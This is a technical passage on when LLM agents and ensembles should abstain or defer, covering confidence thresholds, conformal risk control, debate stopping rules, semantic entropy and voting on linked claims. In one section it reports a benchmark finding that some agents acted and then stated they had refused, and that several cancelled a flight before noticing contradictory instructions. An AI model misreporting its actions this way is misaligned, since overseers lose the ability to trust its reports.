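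Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples raised its score to almost 100%, even on a film-recommendation task that was not in its training data. But the prompt gave the accuracy and the examples showed the multiplication, so the model had learned a comparison that one line of code can do. Its score fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy. Estimating the probability of being correct is the hard part, and models that were not given their accuracy overestimated it in 66% of the cases that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined.

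Zhang and colleagues give another reason to keep the decision about whether to answer outside the model. They compared confidence thresholds with training a model to decline, using three open models and three factual benchmarks. At equal answer rates, a good confidence measure applied to the original model chose which questions to decline as well as TruthRL, the strongest training method they tested. In that comparison, about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. TruthRL still had an advantage, but it came from giving better answers.

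The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold for deciding when to answer. At equal answer rates, these models' average error on answered questions was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and their error was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The threshold is easy to adjust when the consequences of errors or abstentions change, whereas TruthRL's answer rate barely changed when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

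### Choosing a threshold with an error guarantee

If the available confidence scores are too rough for Chow's rule, a developer can set a target for the error among answered and use labelled questions to find a threshold that meets it:

1. For each candidate threshold, count how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong.
2. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error among answered.
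3. Choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target.

The table illustrates this with invented results for 1,000 calibration questions. The target is 10%, and the developer wants 95% confidence in the chosen threshold. With five candidate thresholds, each limit is allowed a 1% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

| Minimum pooled probability | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding limit | Exact limit |
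|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 450 | 22 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 42 | 7.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 750 | 71 | 9.5% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.50 | 900 | 126 | 14.0% | 19.1% | 16.9% |

The Hoeffding limit adds √(log(1/0.01) / (2*n*)) to the observed error, where *n* is the number of answered questions. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit is the highest error rate that would still give a 1% chance of making as few mistakes as were observed.

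Based on the observed error alone, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.70, but the true error there could easily exceed 10%. The exact limit leads to a threshold of 0.80 and an answer rate of 60%. The Hoeffding limit is so loose that no threshold passes.

Strict error targets need a lot of labelled data. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the system must answer 59 calibration questions without a mistake to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to certify at most 1%.

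Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested both limits on seven models, each working alone. Their confidence score measured how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. With a 10% target and the exact limit, the average results over 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA included:

| | Error if it answers everything | Answer rate | Error among answered |
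|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

With Vicuna-7B, the weakest model, the method found no acceptable threshold in 66 of the 100 splits and so certified none, which is the right outcome when the data can't support one.

However, the experiments did not use the procedure that the main theorem covers. The theorem requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a stricter confidence level for each, as in the worked example. The published algorithm instead tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, at the unadjusted level. Dong and Shinnou defend this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method must stop at the first threshold that fails, and their algorithm continues. Average errors were nearly always below the target, so the shortcut seems to work reasonably well, but it lacks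 the stated guarantee.

### Controlling the wrong-action rate instead

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of error. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit the wrong-action rate of a weighted vote. One model answers a question 16 times, and a separate method, such as a reward model trained to rate responses, scores the reasoning in each response. Higher-scoring responses get more weight. The system answers if the leading answer's share of the total weight exceeds a threshold.

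For a target α and *n* calibration questions, the threshold is the lowest one at which the share of all calibration questions answered wrongly is at most

α − (1 − α)/*n*

With α = 0.10 and 200 calibration questions, the highest allowed error rate on those questions is 0.0955, so the system may give up to 19 wrong answers. The limit is slightly below 10% because the calculation counts the next question as wrong too, and (19 + 1)/201 is just under 10%. If the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, the probability of answering the next question wrongly is at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

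The proof relies on the fact that a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers and can turn existing ones into abstentions, so the wrong-action rate never rises as the threshold tightens. The error rate among answered questions can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly correct answers, so controlling that rate requires a different method.

The two targets can lead to different thresholds. In the worked example, a 10% limit on the wrong-action rate allows 99 wrong answers among the 1,000 questions. The developer could therefore use a threshold of 0.70 and answer 75% of questions instead of 60%.

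Whether abstaining improves accuracy depends on how well the vote share separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the system answers only when the vote share passes a threshold. If 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones pass, the system answers 80 questions and gets 72 right, an accuracy of 90%.

Gu and colleagues tested four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Wrong-action rates were close to their targets. Abstention helped much less on the factual questions, where vote shares distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

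In the main result, the weighted vote reached 90.1% accuracy on grade-school mathematics while abstaining on fewer than 5% of problems, compared with 82% for a majority vote. Abstention can explain at most slightly more than half of that improvement, because removing 5% of the majority vote's answers would have raised its accuracy only to 86.3%, even if every removed answer had been wrong. The rest must come from the weighted vote choosing better answers.

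Meeting either target is not equivalent to following Chow's rule, which applies to each question separately. Suppose a system answers 80 questions with a 99% chance of being right and 20 with an 80% chance. Its expected error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target, but at the costs above, sending those 20 questions to a perfect reviewer would reduce the expected cost by 60 units.

### Deciding after each round of a debate

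*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) controls the wrong-action rate of a debate that can stop after any round. The experiments used the same three models as Conformal Social Choice and up to four rounds, counting the initial answers as the first.

After each round, the system averages the agents' probabilities and reduces the debate to two numbers, the highest average and its lead over the second highest. In the running example, this debate state is (0.567, 0.200). The system converts each number to its rank among the calibration questions to measure distances between states.

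It then finds the *k* calibration questions whose states in the same round were most similar, and checks how often the group's answer to them was right. From that share it subtracts two allowances to get a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right:

*L* = share right − *b* − √(log(12/δ) / (2*k*))

The system needs the allowance *b* because the neighbours' states are similar but not identical. It estimates *b* on a separate fifth of the calibration questions. It fits a smooth curve that predicts accuracy from the state, then measures how much the curve can change over the distance to the farthest neighbour.

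The last term allows for chance. The 12 reflects four rounds and three neighbourhood sizes, and it makes the bounds valid for all of them at once, so the system may stop at any round. The conformal guarantee in Conformal Social Choice did not allow this. The system calculates *L* for all three neighbourhood sizes and uses the highest value. Here is an invented example with δ = 0.03:

| Neighbours | Share right | Allowance *b* | Allowance for chance | Lower bound |
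|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.153 | 0.807 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.108 | 0.832 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.844 |

More neighbours reduce the role of chance but include less similar questions. Here the largest group gives the best bound.

The user sets a budget β, the highest acceptable wrong-action rate, which has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε

- δ is the chance that any of the lower bounds is too high. The experiments used 0.03.
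- ε allows for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. The experiments used 0.02.
- α is what remains, and it sets the threshold. The system acts when *L* is at least 1 − α.

With a budget of 0.38, α is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.67, so the system in the example would answer. With a budget of 0.15, the threshold is 0.90, so the system would run another round and defer if no round reached 0.90.

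In the proof, every lower bound is valid except with probability δ. When the system acts on a valid bound, answers in that state are right with probability at least 1 − α. Taking the whole debate into account can lower that probability by at most ε. The probability of acting wrongly is therefore at most the sum of the three risks, δ + α + ε.

### What the guarantee assumes

As in conformal prediction, the calibration questions must be representative of new ones. The method also needs two assumptions that conformal prediction does not. First, *b* must be large enough to cover the real differences between neighbours. Second, debates with the same pair of numbers must be similarly reliable. In any state where the system might act, each debate's true probability of a right answer must be no more than ε below the average for that state.

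The second assumption is hard to satisfy, because a law question and a chemistry question can produce the same two numbers even if the agents are much less reliable on law.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their checks could falsify the assumptions but not prove them. Doubling *b* reduced the answer rate by only one to three points. To test the second assumption, they compared predictions from the two-number state with those from four numbers. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gap where the system acted was 0.021, slightly above the assumed 0.02. But all four numbers came from the same pooled probabilities, so the test would probably miss differences between subjects or kinds of argument.

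### Results on six benchmarks

Wang and colleagues set a separate budget for each benchmark, as a multiple of the error the group of agents would make if it always gave its final-round answer. They used half of each benchmark for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| | Final-round error | Budget | Answer rate | Accuracy when answered | Wrong-action rate |
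|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

On MMLU-Pro, the system answered 71% of questions with 94% accuracy, which is useful if people can review the rest. It stopped after an average of 2.2 rounds, which saved computation. A version that always ran all four rounds answered 69.1% of questions with 94.4% accuracy.

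The budgets are much less impressive, because every one exceeds the final-round error. A system that always gave its final answer would also stay within budget. On MMLU-Pro, it would be wrong on about 16% of questions, and the budget allows 38%. The guarantee is therefore weaker than what the agents already achieve without any rule for deferring.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the four benchmarks where they consider it effective. This is largely because of how they chose the budgets. They tried 20 multiples of the final-round error on part of the calibration data and kept the one that gave the most answers while using at most 10% of the budget.

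They also tested fixed budgets. With a 10% budget, the system answered nothing on any benchmark. This follows from the formula. A 10% budget requires a lower bound of 0.95, but even if all 512 neighbours were right and *b* were zero, the bound would be only 0.924. The threshold from the opening example is out of reach for the same reason, since it would require well over 1,000 neighbours, all of them right.

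With an error budget of 15%, the system answered 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions with 98.0% accuracy. That budget is just below the final-round error of 15.7%, so here the guarantee is slightly better than always answering. But an ordinary confidence threshold tuned for the same budget allowed answers to 97.3% of the questions, with a wrong-action rate of 14.5%. The ordinary threshold is therefore the better choice for someone willing to accept errors on 15% of questions.

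The fairest way to compare these methods is at equal answer rates. The table shows accuracy on answered questions for the budgeted method and for two alternatives with thresholds tuned to roughly match its answer rate. The learned model predicts correctness from five features of the debate.

| | Budgeted method | Confidence threshold | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 88.9% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
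| MMLU-Pro | 93.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.6% |

(On ARC-Challenge, the learned model answered about ten points more of the questions than the others.)

The budgeted method is no better at picking which questions to answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the conference abstract and say they aim to turn a declared budget into a rule before deployment. That would be valuable if the budget were chosen for its real consequences. In the main experiments, however, choosing the budget required labelled data and a search for each benchmark, much like tuning a threshold.

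Tying budgets to the error rate also produces odd results across subjects. Applying the MMLU-Pro multiple to each subject separately gave mathematics a budget of 14% and law a budget of 80%. The system then answered no mathematics questions, although the agents were right on about 94% of them, and answered 74.3% of law questions with 73.0% accuracy. One reasoning task got a budget of 119%, which sets no limit. If a wrong legal answer does as much harm as a wrong mathematical one, there is no good reason for law to have a looser standard.

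The method also needs a lot of data. At a budget of 15%, cutting the searchable calibration questions from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the answer rate on MMLU-Pro from 26.8% to 0.1%. For most developers, a confidence threshold with a tested error limit would be simpler and about as good.

### When individual agents abstain

Under all these rules, the group decides whether to abstain after every agent has answered. Individual agents can also abstain, which can make a vote considerably more accurate. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and four others guess at random. A majority vote of all five is right only 65% of the time. If the four guessers abstain, the group is right 90% of the time.

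The system then has to decide how to count the abstentions. If two agents vote for A, one votes for B and two abstain, the result depends on the rule:

| Treatment of abstentions | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | A wins by two votes to one |
| Require a majority of all five agents | No winner |
| Require at least four agents to vote | Too few votes |
| Treat "abstain" as another option | A ties with "abstain" |

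Ignoring abstentions is risky, because on a hard question the cautious agents may abstain and leave the decision to an overconfident one. A better rule chooses the answer and decides separately whether to give it. An abstention usually provides no reason to prefer one answer to another, so it need not affect which answer wins, but it does suggest that the question is hard. A developer can use labelled questions to measure how often the winning answer is right when zero, one or two agents abstain, and then have the system defer when the accuracy for that number of abstentions is too low.

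A linear pool can similarly treat an abstaining agent as assigning equal probability to every option. This keeps the options in the same order but lowers the probability of the leading one, which makes the system more likely to defer.

The reason for abstaining matters too. If an agent lacks a necessary tool, asking a person to answer the original question may be less useful than asking another agent. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained specialised agents in an assistant for Shopify merchants to report one of four problems to the coordinating model:

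- The request is ambiguous.
- The request is clear, but some information is missing.
- The agent cannot do what the user wants.
- A different agent should handle the request.

For example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original agent searched for customer tags such as "male", and the assistant reported that there were no such customers. The trained agent reported that it had no filters for age or gender, so the assistant could explain this and suggest other criteria.

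Training raised the share of requests that the agents handled correctly from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four problems in the prompt, without training, raised it to only 70.5%. Nearly all the improvement from training came from the agent that groups customers, where almost a quarter of requests called for abstention. The performance of the agent that analyses sales data hardly changed, because fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the assistant's sessions as successful, up from 71.5%.

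Xie and colleagues did not test agents that abstained without giving a reason, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The agents still failed to abstain in about 30% of the cases where they should have.

The project also used group abstention to prepare the training data. Four models classified each request, and the researchers kept an abstention label only if all four agreed. On requests that people had labelled, this raised precision from 90.5% for the best single model to 96.2%, while recall fell from 90.4% to 89.8%.

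### How well do single agents judge when to stop?

Counting members' abstentions is useful only if they abstain at the right times. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that required tools such as email, file storage or bank transfers. In each pair, the agent should act on one version of the task. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

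The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have abstained. The models, which also included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may score higher. But within this group, models better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining.

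Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, passing 28%. They were not noticeably more careful when their actions could change something in the outside world. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output.

The tasks that called for abstention ended in four ways:

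| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| The agent neither refused nor held back | 19.7% |
| The agent took no critical action but did not refuse | 17.8% |
| The agent acted, then stated that it had refused | 2.6% |

The third outcome does no direct damage, but a system waiting for a vote or an explicit abstention would receive neither. The last outcome is rare but especially dangerous. In one task, several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. No rule for counting abstentions can help once an agent has acted. A group can avoid this by letting its members only look things up and propose actions. Only the system can then carry out an action, after applying its rule for answering or deferring.

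## Free-text answers and answers with several claims

Suppose three agents are asked for the capital of Australia and answer "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney". A program that compares the exact text counts three different answers with one vote each. This can't happen on a multiple-choice test, where every agent picks from the same labels. With free text, the system has to group answers that mean the same thing before it can count votes.

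### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual method is semantic clustering, which relies on entailment. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. The system works as follows:

1. Collect several answers to the question.
2. For each pair, ask a language model trained to judge entailment whether each answer entails the other.
3. Put two answers in the same group if entailment holds in both directions.
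4. Calculate *p*(*c*), the share of the answers in each group *c*.

Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all fall in one group, 0.325 if they split nine to one, and 0.693 if they split five to five. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the measure in 2023, and researchers mostly use it to detect when a single model is making up its answers.

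Extra detail can put answers that agree into separate groups. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but the reverse is not true. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that several of a model's answers correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. The entropy was close to its maximum even though nearly all the answers agreed on the city. They fixed this by extracting a short answer from each response before grouping.

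Extraction can fail too. In another of their tests, the program kept only the last sentence of each response, which often didn't contain the answer. Grading the full responses instead raised one model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%.

Entailment works poorly for programs because changing one character can alter what a program does. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead ran every program on the same test inputs and grouped those with identical outputs. Of the five grouping methods they compared, this one produced the entropy that best tracked correctness.

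### Models that agree with themselves but not with each other

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0, but asking other models may reveal the mistake. In the table, three models each answer the question about Australia three times. C stands for Canberra and S for Sydney.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
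| Consistent models that disagree | C, C, C | C, C, C | S, S, S | 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Models that all waver | C, C, S | C, C, S | C, C, S | 0.637 | 0 | 0.637 |
| A shared mistake | S, S, S | S, S, S | S, S, S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The within-model column is the average of the three models' semantic entropies. It is 0 in the first row, so someone who looked only at model 3 would have no reason to doubt its answer, "Sydney".

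Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, add the two parts together and call the result Collaborative Entropy. For *K* models with weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, it is:

(1/*K*) Σᵢ SEᵢ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σ *p*ᵢ(*c*) log(*p*ᵢ(*c*) / *p̄*(*c*))

Here *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the share of model *i*'s answers in group *c*, and *p̄*(*c*) is the weighted average of those shares. In the first row of the table, *p̄* is 2/3 for Canberra and 1/3 for Sydney. Models 1 and 2 each contribute log(1 ÷ 2/3) = 0.405 to the between-model part, and model 3 contributes log(1 ÷ 1/3) = 1.099. The average over the three models is 0.637.

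Wei and colleagues define ensemble semantic entropy as the entropy of the pooled answers, −Σ *p̄*(*c*) log *p̄*(*c*). With equal weights, this equals Collaborative Entropy because the terms containing log *p*ᵢ(*c*) cancel. Only the parts of this total, therefore, distinguish the first row from the second. The distinction is useful because, in the first row, more samples from the models would change nothing and the system needs outside evidence.

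Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid grouping altogether. They score how similar two answers are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, and calculate:

- within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity among one model's own answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers;
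- between-model uncertainty = total − within-model.

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.55 to the other models' answers, the three numbers are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40. This score is computed from text alone, so it works with commercial models. It also applies to one chosen model's answer, whereas the two entropies describe the whole group.

### Effects on abstention

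The table compares scores based only on each model's consistency with itself against the new scores, which also include disagreement between models.

| Test | Result measured | Within-model score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, three models | Accuracy at an 80% answer rate | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| HotpotQA (several linked facts) | Accuracy at an 80% answer rate | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Average of ten tasks | Accuracy at an 80% answer rate | 64.1% | 64.9% |
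| Code, Qwen3-8B | Right programs accepted when 5% of wrong ones are | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B | As above | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| Code, gpt-oss-20B | As above | 40.5% | 60.4% |

The first row shows no benefit from Collaborative Entropy. Sun and colleagues emphasise a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. On 200 questions, Collaborative Entropy raised AUROC from 0.687 to 0.772. This gain is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, because both measures are meant to describe the same ranking and a gain this large should have improved abstention.

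Sun and colleagues also report that reweighting two models with their score raised accuracy by 39%. The published procedure cannot explain this gain, because it replaces each model's distribution with its single most common answer before setting the weights by entropy. Every model's entropy is then 0, so the weights never change.

The next two rows come from Hamidieh and colleagues, who tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, keeping the number of samples equal. Accuracy at an 80% answer rate rose on eight of the ten tasks but fell on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

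The benefit was larger when the system answered fewer questions. Averaged over all answer rates, the error rate among answered questions on HotpotQA fell from 30.4% to 20.6%. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, disagreement with other models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the score can detect some confident mistakes.

Disagreement between models is a poor sign of error when a question has many good answers. Two models can write different but accurate summaries of the same article. On seven of the ten tasks, including summarisation, disagreement between models was, on its own, a worse sign of error than within-model uncertainty.

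The code results are much stronger. Wei and colleagues compared 12 programs from one model with six from each of two. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B, the single-model figure almost exactly doubles if the system may accept 10% of wrong programs instead of 5%. This suggests that more than 10% of the wrong programs had an entropy of 0, which would mean that no threshold was strict enough and the researchers had to interpolate. Adding a second model separated many of those cases, but some of the gain may have come from choosing the pair's final program from a different pool.

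None of these scores can detect an error that every model makes. If all the models always give the same wrong answer, as in the last row of the Canberra table, every score is 0. Wei and colleagues looked at easy problems for which at least three of six programs were wrong. Five or more of the six shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. With three programs from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

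An outside check can catch some of the remaining errors. In a second experiment, two smaller models either returned a program or passed the problem to a much larger model. When this decision used both their agreement and the problem's public tests, the smaller models answered 69.8% of problems themselves, and 92.1% of those programs were correct. When it used agreement alone, they answered 73.5%, and 74.4% of those programs were correct.

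### Keeping several meanings

A system can also return a set of answers when its models disagree. The method in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) returns a single answer only if the lowest probability any model gives it is higher than the highest probability any model gives any other answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer whose highest probability is at least as large as the largest of the answers' lowest probabilities.

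In the running example, B's lowest probability (0.40) is below A's highest (0.55), so the system doesn't commit to a single answer. It drops C and D, whose highest probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04, and returns {A, B}. Adding agents can widen these ranges but never narrow them, so a larger group commits less often unless the agents agree closely.

For free text, the method adds up the probabilities of phrasings that mean the same thing. On conversational questions about a passage, the system committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of questions, depending on the model. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one reduced this to between 4% and 8%. But with intact passages and an 80% answer rate, the method was only slightly more accurate than averaging the same models' probabilities (85.0% against 84.5% for Gemma 2 9B). Manchingal and colleagues used five fine-tuned versions of one base model, so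 all five can agree on an error learned in the original training. The sets also have no coverage guarantee.

### Misleading tests of uncertainty scores

A high AUROC does not show that a score is useful for deciding when to defer. Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy as a way to decide when a model with 1 billion parameters should pass a question to one with 12 billion. They sampled one small model rather than comparing several, but most of the problems they found could affect any of the scores above:

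- The score may predict the wrong thing. On grade-school mathematics, entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. For predicting which mistakes the larger model would fix, the figure was only 0.734.
- The score may just measure difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy had an AUROC of 0.830, while counting the digits and operations in the question gave 0.839. On the grade-school problems, the better of two difficulty estimates reached only 0.649, so entropy added real information there.
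- There may be little to gain. On the artificial problems, the larger model was right 65.6% of the time, and a perfect choice between the two models would have been right 67.7% of the time.
- Sampling may cost more than it saves. If one answer from the larger model costs as much as 12 from the small one, taking ten samples and escalating 56% of questions costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units. Always using the larger model costs 12. With five samples, entropy predicted mistakes about as well, and the total cost fell below 12.
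- A result may not carry over to another dataset. A method that looked up the outcomes of similar past questions predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on the artificial problems but 0.518 on the grade-school ones.

Pishehvar and colleagues also found that repeating a test on the same questions could change the AUROC by about 0.04, so Collaborative Entropy's 0.013 advantage over semantic entropy with two models could easily be noise. The cost of sampling matters less if the system defers to a person, whose time usually costs far more than a few extra model calls. Whichever score they use, developers who want an error guarantee still have to set its threshold on labelled questions.

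### Asking other models to object

In an earlier approach, other models criticise or challenge an answer before the system decides whether to give it. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposed two versions, neither of which needs labelled questions.

In Cooperate, one model answers the question and reviewers write feedback on the answer. A judge model reads the feedback and decides whether to accept the answer or abstain. The reviewers can be different models, or one model that first writes background passages on different subjects and then reviews the answer once with each passage.

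In Compete, one model answers the question, and other models write alternative answers, each with a passage of supporting information. The first model then answers again once for each passage, with that passage in its prompt. If its answer changes in most cases, the system abstains.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods with Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four tasks. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, one of their methods decided better when to abstain than any of 11 alternatives, by up to 19.3%.

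However, the methods compared answered different shares of the questions. On MMLU with ChatGPT, the reported scores imply that Compete answered about 34% of questions and got 94.7% of those right. A threshold on self-consistency answered about 80% and got 76.6% of those right. If a right decision means giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one, Compete made the right decision on 60.2% of questions and the threshold on 74.3%. But the threshold needed labelled questions, which Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

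Later studies did not test these two methods directly, but their findings are relevant. Compete treats a changed answer as a sign of low confidence, but Shu found that some models change their verdicts far more readily than others. A model that changes its answers easily would abstain on questions it had answered correctly, while one that rarely changes them would keep its mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues' results also suggest that other models' plain answers contain useful information, so a developer should check whether criticism adds enough to justify the extra calls.

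### When claims win separately but contradict each other

So far we have treated each answer as right or wrong as a whole. Longer answers contain several claims, and agents may agree on only some of them. One solution is to vote on each claim separately, but this can fail if the claims are logically linked.

Suppose three agents review a contract dispute. P is the claim that the contract was valid, and Q is the claim that the supplier broke it.

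| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts that the contract was valid and that the supplier broke it, while denying that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It arises from combining sets of judgements that are each coherent, as do the cycles behind Arrow's theorem.

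### Requiring more than two-thirds support

One solution is to accept a claim only if more than two-thirds of the agents support it and reject it only if more than two-thirds support its negation. Otherwise, the system takes no position on that claim.

To see why this prevents the contradiction, suppose a system with *n* agents accepted P, Q and "not both". For each statement, fewer than *n*/3 agents would fail to support it, so fewer than *n* agents in total would fail to support at least one of the three. At least one agent would then have to support all three. No consistent agent can do that, so the system can't accept all three. The same argument rules out the other possible contradictions between these claims, such as accepting "P and Q" while rejecting P.

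Support from exactly two-thirds of the agents is not enough, because P, Q and "not both" each have that much support in the example and cannot all be true. With three agents, "more than two-thirds" means all three, so the system would take no position on any of these claims.

A larger group can settle more. Suppose that, of ten agents, four accept both claims, three accept only P and three accept only Q.

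| | Support | Simple majority | More than two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 of 10 | Accept | Accept |
| Q | 7 of 10 | Accept | Accept |
| Not both | 6 of 10 | Accept | No position |

The two-thirds rule accepts P and Q separately, but neither accepts nor rejects the claim that both are true. This avoids a contradiction, but readers will combine the two claims into a conclusion that six of the ten agents reject. The system should mark the combined claim as unresolved and show how the agents split, or pass that part of the answer to a person.

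The drawback of this rule is that the system abstains on some claims. If three independent agents are each right about a claim 80% of the time, they are unanimous 52% of the time, and 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. A majority vote would decide every claim but be wrong 10.4% of the time. With ten such agents, the system needs seven to agree and abstains on about 12% of claims. If the agents shared errors, their unanimous verdicts would be wrong more often.

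Answers with more linked claims need a higher threshold. If an answer has *m* premises, those premises and the claim that they are not all true make *m* + 1 statements that cannot all be accepted. By the same counting argument, support for each statement must exceed *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 75% for three premises and 90% for nine. The system would therefore take a position on very few claims in a long argument unless the agents were almost unanimous.

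### Deciding the premises first

The system could instead vote only on P and Q and derive the conclusion from the results, which always produces a complete and consistent answer. In the three-agent example, it would accept both premises and conclude that the contract was valid and the supplier broke it, although two of the three agents disagree. Voting only on the conclusion would give the opposite result, without settling which premise is false.

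The table shows how often each approach reaches the correct conclusion if three agents are each right about each premise 80% of the time and all errors are independent.

| | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One premise is true | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither premise is true | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the premises is better at recognising when both are true, while voting on the conclusion is slightly better at rejecting a false conclusion, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Neither approach abstains, so a system that must avoid weakly supported claims still needs a stricter threshold.

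There seem to be no published tests of these rules on language-model agents, and two of their requirements could be hard to meet. First, the system needs every agent's view on every claim. An answer that doesn't mention Q is not a vote against it, so the system should ask each agent about each claim. Second, the proof assumes that each agent is consistent, but a model asked separately about P, Q, and "P and Q" may accept the first two and deny the third. Asking only about the premises and calculating the conclusion in code prevents this.

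It is also unclear how often the dilemma would arise in practice. It requires agents to reject different premises, and agents that make the same mistakes would tend to reject the same premise.
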